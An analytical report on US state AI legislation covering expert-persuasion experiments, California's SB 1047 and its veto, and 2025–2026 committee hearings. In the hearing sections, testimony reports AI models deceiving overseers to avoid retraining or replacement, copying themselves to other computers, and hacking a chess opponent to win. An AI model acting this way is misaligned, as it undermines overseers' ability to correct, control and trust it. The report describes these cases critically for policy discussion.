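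For each subject, a random group of respondents read one sentence reporting what experts at several universities had concluded. The conclusions were that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that GM foods are safe to eat, and that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. Everyone estimated how many experts held that view and gave their own position on the policy, on a seven-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. The scale for GM foods ran from moderate support to strong opposition. The control group answered first without the sentence, then read it and answered again. Lee could therefore compare people who had read the sentence with people who hadn't, and see whether people in the control group changed their answers after reading it.

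On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents who had read the sentence were closer to the experts' side by 0.08 on GM foods and 0.09 on rent control, or about half a step on the seven-point scale. The difference on needle exchanges was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. When the control group read the sentence and answered again, they moved by 0.03 to 0.06 on average, and the shifts were statistically significant on all three subjects. They might have moved partly because the second question began "In light of this information", which implies that the information should matter.

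Lee concludes that policymakers shift their views towards the evidence whether or not it fits their party's position. In the main analysis, Lee found no significant difference between the parties. The results are more mixed in the study's online appendix, where Lee also sorted answers by whether they agreed with the expert finding. The table below gives the percentages implied by that analysis. Agreement means supporting needle exchanges, opposing a ban on GM foods, or opposing rent control.

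| Policy | Democrats who agreed, without and with the sentence | Republicans who agreed, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 82% and 86% | 47% and 45% |
| GM foods | 34% and 44% | 44% and 55% |
| Rent control | 13% and 18% | 49% and 70% |

Republicans moved by 21 points on rent control, where the finding suited them, while Democrats moved by only 5, a statistically significant difference. On needle exchanges, where the finding was awkward for them, Republicans didn't move towards it at all. Most of the other changes in the table are small enough to be noise. Lee acknowledges that coding the answers this way gives stronger evidence of partisan bias, alongside a real wish to be accurate.

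Ceiling effects complicate the comparison. Many Democrats already strongly supported needle exchanges, so they couldn't move any further up the scale. Their small shift may therefore not reflect how willing they were to accept the evidence. Lee notes that, for this reason, the study can't rule out partisan bias.

People can also accept an expert finding without changing their position. The sentence on needle exchanges clearly raised respondents' estimates of how many experts held that view, but had little effect on their support for the policy. This can be reasonable. A legislator can believe that rent control doesn't increase the overall supply of housing and still want it because it protects current tenants. Similarly, a legislator could accept that a frontier model might be dangerous and still oppose a state bill because they think Congress should deal with the danger.

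The sample included county and local officials as well as state legislators. Roughly a quarter of the answers came from legislative staff, but the results were similar without them. Respondents tended to come from more urban and less conservative places than policymakers in general. At the state level, Donald Trump had won 39% of the 2016 vote in the median respondent's district, compared with 51% in the median district nationwide. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, 2024) reran Lee's published code and found the results "nearly perfectly replicable", with minor discrepancies. This checked the calculations but did not repeat the experiment on different officials. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment on local officials, which also found that strong evidence can shift attitudes.

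Lee's respondents had an easier task than a legislator at a hearing on an AI safety bill. They read one settled finding, with no opposing witness, and nobody outside the survey would learn how they answered. Experts on AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a given bill would prevent one, so a legislator who wants to follow expert advice must first decide which experts to follow.

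### Briefings on real bills

Some field experiments come closer to actual legislative decisions. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They gave randomly chosen legislators policy information about pending bills or budget items, then checked whether those legislators publicly supported the proposals.

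In a southern state, a disabled veteran lobbying as a citizen briefed legislators in their offices. Each briefing covered four bills chosen at random from 16 on veterans' affairs. A non-partisan staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators. Camp and colleagues then measured how often legislators cosponsored the bills, which means publicly adding their names to them. The rate was 16.3% in the control group, 13.5% after a briefing from the veteran and 26.7% after one from the staffer.

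The staffer's raw advantage looks large partly because chance gave the staffer a disproportionate share of two already popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gain was 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10, so the experiment alone doesn't show that the staffer had any effect. The abstract's statement that the information was influential when it came from a staffer is too strong.

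An earlier experiment makes a real effect more plausible. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators in an unnamed southern state on bills chosen at random. Camp and colleagues report that such briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, compared with the nearly 10% of members who cosponsored a typical veterans' bill. This is some of the best evidence that information can change what legislators do, though veterans' bills are popular with both parties and cosponsoring a bill is not the same as voting for it.

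The other three experiments took place in a northern state. Lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. In the first two, the control group received the same request without the research. Legislators who got the research tweeted less often than those who didn't, by 1.4% to 2.9% in the first experiment and 2.4% to 3.4% in the second. In the third, the lobbyists didn't contact the control group, and nobody in either group tweeted. Tweets are a poor measure of private influence, and these differences are small enough to be chance. But the experiments provide no evidence that an emailed fact sheet from an interested party wins public support.

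Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are choosing subjects and drafting bills. Their experiments began after most of the bills' text was settled. Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators at that early stage, when many states had no AI law and few legislators had a position to defend.

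## 2024: California's SB 1047 passes and is vetoed

In early 2023, the office of Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, began consulting experts in AI companies, universities and policy groups. That September, Wiener published an outline of a bill to invite comments, but received few. He then asked outside groups to help turn it into a full text, Nathan Calvin recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast recorded while the bill was pending. Calvin worked for one of those groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill along with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and he and the committees amended it ten times before it reached the governor.

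### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. No model had reached the $100 million threshold by July 2024, according to an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News.

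The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

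Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, a forerunner of the safety framework in later laws, had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy. The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

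The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, and the state would have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order.

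Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. A court could consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies, but none of these would settle the case. In June, Wiener had described the liability more narrowly, telling a committee that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe and only if the developer had skipped the safety evaluation. Under the final text, the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred, and a developer that had done the evaluation could still lose.

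### Could developers go to prison?

By the summer, opponents were telling start-up founders that the bill could put them in prison. Wiener called this a scare tactic at a hearing on 2 July and said, "This bill is not going to send any AI developers to prison" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). The version before the committee required developers to certify certain things to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener compared this to a driver's licence application or a tax return, where a lie is a crime but an honest mistake isn't.

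Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, said developers would have to certify that a model would not lead to certain outcomes, no matter how a third party used it. Wiener replied that developers would certify only that they had done a safety evaluation and what it had found, and that the bill did not require them to guarantee that a model would cause no harm.

The claim about prison had a small basis in fact, since perjury is a felony in California and an executive who knowingly lied in a certification could have faced charges. But the perjury clause wouldn't have punished anyone for failing to foresee what a model would do. Wiener removed the clause in August, and the final bill instead required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

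### The case for the bill

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers who developed the methods behind modern AI, endorsed the bill in August, LAist reported. In an open letter, they argued that the next generations of models could help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and that the bill was the minimum needed for effective regulation.

Supporters at the hearings relied more on what companies had already promised. At a summit in Seoul that May, the leading developers had committed to evaluating their models for severe risks. Ari Kagan, a start-up founder who spoke for Economic Security California Action, said that companies that keep voluntary promises fall behind those that don't. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, added that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI and that safety staff had been leaving OpenAI.

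At a hearing on 18 June 2024, Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the Assembly, asked how long the tests would take (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and took no position on the bill, estimated that testing took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. That would be less than 10% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Painter also said that companies tested in different ways and that methods were still emerging.

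That last point helps explain why the companies' promises didn't end the argument. A company can be willing to test its models and still not want a court to decide, after a disaster, whether its tests were good enough. Wiener thought the main objection was liability. He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue under ordinary tort law, which is much broader than the bill. But when Joe Patterson, a Republican, asked whether the bill would stop those lawsuits, Wiener said it wouldn't, so companies would have faced the bill's liability in addition to what they already faced under tort law.

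### The case against it

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the July hearing that the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to pay for research into better benchmarks and rely on public and commercial pressure to make companies do well on them. He said nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener answered that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s. Stoica's proposal also has a gap, because customers may avoid a model that gives them bad answers but have less reason to avoid one that could help a stranger build a weapon.

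Open models were a harder problem for the bill's supporters. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer can't take them back. Stoica predicted that the bill would discourage open development in California and that within a year everyone would be using open models from abroad, probably China. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, argued in an August article that the bill would hurt academic researchers and small companies that build on open models. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with a similar warning.

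Wiener made two changes in response. The shutdown duty applied only to models still under the developer's control, and a company that fine-tuned a model heavily enough became responsible for the result. But the original developer remained responsible for copies with lighter changes, including those with their safeguards removed. Removing the safeguards from an open model can cost far less than the $10 million in fine-tuning needed to shift responsibility. Reasonable care might therefore have required developers not to publish the weights of a model capable of critical harm. This restricted open models in a way that Wiener's "light touch" label for the bill obscured, though supporters could see the restriction as the bill's purpose.

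Calvin opened the podcast discussion by arguing that companies were under intense commercial pressure to release models quickly, and that the state shouldn't wait for certainty because laws take so long to pass and implement. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, objected to a central AI regulator. He noted on the same podcast that there is no department of electricity or of computers, although people can misuse both. He expected existing professions and industries to use such an agency to keep AI out of their markets. The August amendments moved partway towards Ball's position by replacing a planned Frontier Model Division with the smaller board.

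Eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Governor Gavin Newsom in August to veto the bill if it passed. They thought the science of testing was too immature to support the bill's requirements. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Wiener replied to such objections that he would prefer a uniform federal law, but that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s except the one on TikTok.

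Legislators could not easily take guidance from the experts at these hearings, because eminent computer scientists contradicted each other and some had a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks's sister organisation backed the bill, and Stoica had co-founded several companies that sold AI products. By contrast, when Colorado debated facial recognition in 2022, every academic who gave evidence was on the same side.

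### How the parties voted

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the dates and totals below. The party figures for the two committees come from Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) and its June counterpart. For the Assembly floor vote, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists members by name, and the table groups them by party.

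| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes–no | Party split, where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary | 9–0 | |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0 | |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | 5–0 | All 5 Democrats yes; 2 Republicans did not vote |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 | |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy | 8–0 | All 8 Democrats yes; 3 Republicans did not vote |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1 | |
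| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 | |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 | Democrats 46–7, 9 not voting; Republicans 2–9, 6 not voting |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 | |

*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. One member probably changed their vote after the first count, which the Assembly allows.

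A California bill needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If members who didn't vote are counted as opposed, 74% of Assembly Democrats and 12% of Assembly Republicans supported SB 1047. Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan, but only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill.

At least one of the Republicans who abstained early on, Patterson, seems to have been undecided. In June, he said he wanted more time to hear from the companies affected, and told Wiener that his aim wasn't "crazy". In July, he said that developers should test their models but that the penalties might drive investment away. He voted no in August. Irwin, who had doubted that the state could hire enough experts to staff a regulator, voted for the bill in committee and against it on the floor.

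Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, although the August amendments had weakened the bill. The campaign against the bill is a more likely explanation for this than the amendments. Wiener said in June that heavy feedback had begun only about two months earlier.

On the same afternoon as it voted on SB 1047, the Assembly passed SB 942, which required large AI companies to label AI-generated content and offer a tool for detecting it. SB 942 passed 73 to 0, with support from eight of the nine Republicans who had opposed SB 1047. These members were willing to impose requirements on AI companies. The two bills differed in subject, cost and liability, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell which difference mattered, but Patterson's comments suggest it was the penalties.

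### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he accepted much of Wiener's case, agreeing that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. But he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, because a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous and the law might give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for setting strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

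Newsom's concern about small models is a reason to regulate more developers, but his concern about basic uses is a reason to require less of them. The bill let a state agency update the computing threshold each year from 2027, which partly met his call for adaptability. However, the $100 million test would have changed only with inflation, so the agency could never have extended the bill to dangerous models that cost less to train. The computing threshold was probably not decisive in the veto, since SB 53, the narrower successor that Newsom signed in 2025, also uses 10^26 operations.

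The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly. Wiener had said in July that California legislators hadn't overridden a governor in almost half a century.

Colorado had already taken the approach that Newsom seemed to prefer, regulating AI by how people use it. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed with reservations in May 2024, covered systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required both developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, whatever the model's size. The law therefore applied to far more companies than SB 1047 would have, including many outside the technology industry, and they pressed for changes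 before it took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026 and have since revised the law.

### The working group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and helped write its advice on what should replace the bill.

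The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, security practices and pre-release testing. It also called for legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in good faith, and for a system for reporting serious incidents to the government. To determine which developers to cover, it suggested combining training compute with other measures rather than relying on a single one. The report endorsed no particular bill. It focused on giving the public and the government better information, whereas SB 1047 would also have banned risky releases and created new liability.

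Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Several had also been in SB 1047, including whistleblower protections, incident reports and published safety protocols, but Wiener could now present them as advice from the governor's own experts.

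## May 2025 to January 2026: what experts told legislative committees

Between May 2025 and January 2026, legislative committees in California, Michigan and New York heard expert testimony on AI. California's committee wanted a general account of the risks and was not considering a bill. Michigan's was considering a Republican-sponsored bill on frontier AI, and New York's wanted reactions to a bill on automated decisions.

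| | California | Michigan | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 May 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Committee | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | House Judiciary | Senate Internet and Technology |
| Subject | Automated decisions and frontier models | HB 4668 on frontier developers, HB 4667 on crimes committed with AI | S1169A, the New York AI Act, on automated decisions |
| Witnesses | Six invited experts | Two from AI safety groups, according to press reports | 20, from unions, industry, universities and advocacy groups |
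| Vote that day | None | None reported | None |

### California's first panel: automated decisions

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the California committee, had planned the hearing before Congress began considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. She called the ban "simply reckless" in her opening remarks, according to the CalMatters transcript. She wanted members to understand the difference between "concrete and commonplace individual harms" and more speculative, potentially catastrophic ones, so she gave each its own panel.

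Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the first panel that many automated decision systems barely work. Tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend are right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula using only the defendant's age and number of prior arrests is just as accurate. He said the worry about frontier models is the opposite, that they are too capable. The two problems need different tests. An auditor can check a hiring tool against the decisions it has already made, but a frontier developer has to look for dangerous abilities that people may not have used yet.

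Alondra Nelson, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that one automated decision can lead to others, as when someone rejected by a biased hiring tool then struggles to get credit. One of her examples was Robert Williams, whose wrongful arrest was also among the stories in the 2021 email experiment. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing company, said she used to get about two sales calls a week from companies that expected regulation, but had received none since the 2024 election. This is some evidence that companies prepare for a law before it exists, though it comes from one firm, which would gain from a law requiring audits.

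Alexandra Macedo, who represents a farming district, was the only Republican who spoke. She said she was new to the subject and asked how the United States could compete with China if it regulated more, whether AI was more biased than the people it replaced, and what regulation would cost California businesses. Nelson answered that China regulates AI fairly heavily. On bias, O'Neil cited a paper in which a language model assumed teachers were women even more often than they are. She said researchers could develop direct comparisons of human and machine bias, but that many companies didn't want to do the work. No witness had a figure for the cost.

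Bauer-Kahan then said she had been hearing the complaint that there were too few auditors to make an audit requirement work. O'Neil and Narayanan both said plenty of people wanted to do the work. O'Neil blamed a lack of demand for audits, and Narayanan blamed companies that wouldn't open their systems to outsiders. When Macedo asked how many auditors the state would need, O'Neil guessed eight viable companies and predicted that the big consulting firms would enter the market. Macedo replied that this meant a very large number of auditors and could be very expensive.

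Macedo asked the second panel no questions. Her questions were about audits for discrimination, though they are sometimes relevant to frontier bills, several of which require audits. Only Democratic members questioned the witnesses about catastrophic risk.

### Bengio on loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047 the year before, spoke to the second panel by video. He argued that AI systems were improving steadily at reasoning and planning, two of the main areas where they still lagged behind people, and that competition discouraged companies from spending enough on safety. He described recent experiments in which models deceived the people overseeing them or worked against their instructions, apparently to avoid being replaced or retrained. Companies were also building agents, which act for longer without supervision. Bengio thought governments should take precautions because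 nobody could show that the chance of a catastrophe was tiny.

The experiments used invented scenarios, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they do in ordinary use. Bengio said that there was no immediate danger and that researchers didn't yet know why the behaviour occurred.

His argument for precaution is strongest for measures that cost little, because a legislature can't work out how much to spend on preventing a harm if the probability is unknown. The measure he considered most urgent was fairly cheap. He wanted companies to disclose their safety protocols, how they test for dangerous capabilities and the results. He said companies would then behave better to protect their reputations, and a judge would have the information if someone later sued.

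He also proposed requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators do. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they would have a reason to assess it properly. But they usually set premiums from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

### Where the seven-month figure stands now

To show how fast AI was advancing, Bengio relied mainly on a graph from METR, the non-profit whose Chris Painter had testified on SB 1047. The graph showed that the length of task an AI system could complete was doubling every seven months. If that continued, he said, AI could plausibly match people on this measure of planning within five years.

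METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

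If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the estimates that January with more tasks, gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

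Bengio's figure is still about right for the whole period, but it understates the recent pace. The estimates for shorter periods use fewer models, and METR puts the range for the 131-day figure at 107 to 161 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons of individual models were much less certain.

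The test is also becoming too easy for the latest models. METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

Bengio's forecast is harder to assess than his figure. The best model METR had measured by the hearing had a horizon of about two hours on the revised tasks. If that doubled every 196 days for five years, it would reach about 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. That would be extraordinary, but METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than most real jobs, and a system that succeeds only half the time would be too unreliable for many of them.

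### Esvelt on biological weapons

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, called himself a techno-optimist and said he wanted safeguards partly because a disaster would turn the public against both AI and biotechnology. He worried that AI would let more people cause a pandemic, by giving them ideas or helping them through the laboratory work.

Esvelt cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists at diagnosing what had gone wrong in an experiment, with each expert answering questions in their own specialty. The questions were short, and he said nobody knew whether a model could guide someone through an entire project. Models still made mistakes that would waste a novice's time. "I'm not saying it's a huge risk right now," he told the committee.

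The year before, news outlets had reported on studies finding that AI gave no significant help with such work. Esvelt replied that the studies were too small to rule out an effect, and that models had improved a great deal since early 2024. He is right that a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect, though it doesn't support his case either. A larger trial with biology students was due to run that summer.

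Esvelt had also tested models himself and rated them by how much a user already had to know before a model would reveal a new threat. The month before, he had learned something new about a threat from a model for the first time. He considered the threat relatively minor because it couldn't spread from person to person. This was one expert's judgement of his own conversations with a model, and legislators had no way to check it. Such evidence is unusually hard for outsiders to examine because publishing the details would be dangerous.

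His most concrete finding was about DNA suppliers and had little to do with AI. His team had used a false name to order DNA fragments of a past pandemic virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, which was legal. He asked California to close that gap. An AI safety bill wouldn't close it, and a law on DNA suppliers might prevent more harm for less money, since it would also stop people who never used AI. For AI itself, he suggested mandatory safety tests for the largest models and perhaps restricting some knowledge of viruses to authorised researchers.

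### Cuéllar on acting without full evidence

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was one of the three leaders of the governor's working group on frontier AI, whose draft report was already public. He addressed a problem that Bauer-Kahan had raised with Bengio: the governor's advisers wanted policy based on evidence, but the clearest evidence of a catastrophic risk would come too late.

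Cuéllar answered that legislators can also reason from theory and history. As an analogy, he said that nobody needs to set off certain explosives to know that they are dangerous. The analogy has limits, because the physics of explosives is well understood, unlike the behaviour of future AI models. But he used it to support transparency, which would produce some of the missing evidence. He wanted companies to disclose how they manage risk and report serious incidents, and he wanted outsiders to check some of what they said.

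Cuéllar also cited the result about virologists that Esvelt had just presented. Both were describing the same test, so Cuéllar's testimony did not independently confirm the number.

### What the chair asked

Gail Pellerin, a Democrat, asked the second panel what gave Bengio hope, and asked Esvelt whether someone could ask a model for the cheapest way to spread a virus. Bauer-Kahan asked most of the other questions, including several objections that had helped defeat SB 1047.

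**Compute thresholds.** She asked how to answer the criticism that training compute is an arbitrary test. Bengio said a threshold spares small companies unnecessary testing, and that a law can let a regulator change the number as technology improves. Cuéllar, like his group's report, treated compute as one measure among several. Esvelt defended compute thresholds as a way to find new risks early, since those risks should appear first in the most powerful models. He had said in his presentation that small models "don't matter", but conceded that they eventually catch up with what frontier models can do. He said the aim of a threshold was to gain time before that happens.

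**Open models.** Bauer-Kahan said she was struggling with open models because they help academic researchers but also put capable systems in more hands. Esvelt thought they had done more good than harm so far, but that this would reverse as soon as one made it easy enough to cause a pandemic and somebody used it to do so. Bengio wanted an independent tester to help decide whether each model was safe to release. This would go well beyond transparency, since a developer could lose the right to publish its model.

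Cuéllar admitted that the people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that build them. He suggested starting outside evaluations with something simple, such as checking that a company takes its own safety policy seriously. Bengio described a draft European code that would let a company run a test itself if it could show that no qualified outsider was available.

Repeating Macedo's earlier question, Bauer-Kahan asked Bengio whether California should regulate less so that American companies could compete with China. He said no, because the country had to avoid both falling behind and causing a disaster, and could work on both problems at once. He didn't say what to do if safety rules slowed a company down, which is what worries people who argue for less regulation on these grounds.

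She also asked whether experts agreed that catastrophic risks needed attention. "Oh, there definitely is disagreement," Bengio said. He explained that some researchers think human-level AI is decades away, and others trust market forces to keep companies careful. Nobody on the panel held either view, so members heard the opposing case only from Bengio, who summarised it fairly but rejected it.

Bauer-Kahan recalled asking scientists at a national laboratory whether someone could just cut the power to a dangerous model. They had told her that the model would copy itself across the internet, and that stopping it would mean shutting down the world's electricity. Bengio replied that researchers had recently observed models copying themselves to other computers. A more sceptical witness would probably have pointed out that copying in an experiment is very different from surviving everywhere on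 the internet, where a frontier model would also need a great deal of specialised hardware to run.

### Michigan's HB 4668

A month later, Michigan's House Judiciary Committee heard testimony on HB 4668, which Sarah Lightner, a Republican, had introduced the day before. The bill would require the largest developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol. Nichols writes in Michigan Advance that it covers risks of death or serious harm to more than 100 people, or over $100 million in damage. Most frontier bills set the damage figure ten times higher. HB 4668 would also require outside audits and protect whistleblowers, so it is stricter than a pure transparency bill.

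Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a Washington group, testified for the Michigan bill. He said AI had gone from failing at simple arithmetic to winning mathematics competitions in a few years, and that it could help people launch major cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Like SB 1047's supporters, he thought competition would tempt companies to cut corners on their voluntary safety protocols. He didn't want Michigan to wait for Congress or for a tragedy. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* also quotes his warning that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control".

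Doris added that many experts feared being "in a much scarier place" within a year. METR's results since then support him on AI capabilities but don't measure how much more dangerous the world has become.

Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment told the committee about models that hacked their opponent when told to win at chess. Cuéllar had mentioned a similar result in California. Kroth asked members to imagine similar behaviour in a hospital or an industrial control system, and described a hypothetical AI that dumps a factory's toxic waste in a river to save money. These examples are easy to follow, but the step from a chess game to a factory is speculation, and a company whose software dumped waste in a river would already be subject to environmental law.

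Lightner presented her companion bill, HB 4667, as protection for crime victims. It would add a mandatory eight-year sentence for using AI to commit a crime. She gave the example of a grandmother cheated by a fake recording of her granddaughter's voice. Such crimes are a more familiar subject for a judiciary committee than loss of control. Pairing the two bills may have made the frontier bill easier to present, although there is no evidence that Lightner intended this.

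The two press reports name no witness against either bill, but the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, opposed the bills in *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*. It predicted that they would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to Asia. That is hard to believe of HB 4668, because the few companies that spend enough to be covered are mostly based in other states already.

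The committee approved HB 4668 in September without amending it, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). The bill then went to the House's technology committee, and LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2025) lists no further action on it.

### New York's argument about auditors

The New York hearing was about S1169A, a bill sponsored by Kristen Gonzalez, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's technology committee. It would require audits of AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. People would get advance notice and could opt out, appeal to a human or sue. Gonzalez's *Hearing Report* (2026) summarises the testimony panel by panel. It is detailed, but she is describing a debate about her own bill, so its remarks about which witnesses dodged a question call for some caution.

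Macedo's question about auditors came up again, and this time the witnesses disagreed. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, a trade group, said there was no mature auditing industry or agreed standard, so companies would look for auditors who gave favourable results. Danny Manimbo, whose firm carries out audits, answered that there had been an international standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, since 2023. Certification cost $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year and towards the lower end of that range in the next two.

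Those figures are more useful than anything the California committee heard, but they bear on a narrower question. Manimbo said ISO 42001 covers how a company governs its AI and doesn't regulate what the system produces. A company could hold the certificate and still use a hiring tool that discriminates. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, who supported the bill, partly agreed with industry. She said no existing framework could be used to pass or fail an algorithm, and she wanted New York to write one that could.

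Michelle Hinchey, a Democratic senator, accused the industry witnesses of contradicting themselves. They said existing discrimination law was enough, but also that state rules were unworkable and the country needed a national standard. Gonzalez's report treats this as a contradiction, but someone could consistently think that current law is adequate and that any new rules should be federal. Gustavo Rivera, another Democrat, asked the harder question of whether companies had argued in court that discrimination law doesn't apply to their AI tools. Spyropoulos said he couldn't speak to specific cases.

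### Present harms or future catastrophes

Catastrophic risk hardly came up at the New York hearing, though the governor had signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, the month before. One written submission, *Testimony* (2026), objected to the law's approach. It accepted that the state must regulate AI disasters, but argued that defining high risk by mass deaths and computing costs "excludes real and current harms" that fall mostly on marginalised and working-class people. It proposed that the state judge a system by what people use it for, whatever its size.

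A good deal of evidence supports this complaint. The witnesses in New York and on California's first panel could name people an automated system had hurt. In New York, Sorelle Friedler described a hospital patient who lost her opioid prescription because a database had mixed up her records with her dog's. Bengio and Esvelt cited experiments and forecasts, but no people who had already been harmed. New York had also passed its frontier law while S1169A was still in committee.

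But that order doesn't show that attention to catastrophic risk delayed S1169A. A frontier law covers a handful of very large companies, while S1169A would cover hospitals, landlords, employers and many others. The hearing showed how much opposition such broad coverage creates. The Greater New York Hospital Association opposed the audit requirement, and a human resources association said the costs would fall heavily on small employers. Colorado's AI Act had faced the same kind of opposition.

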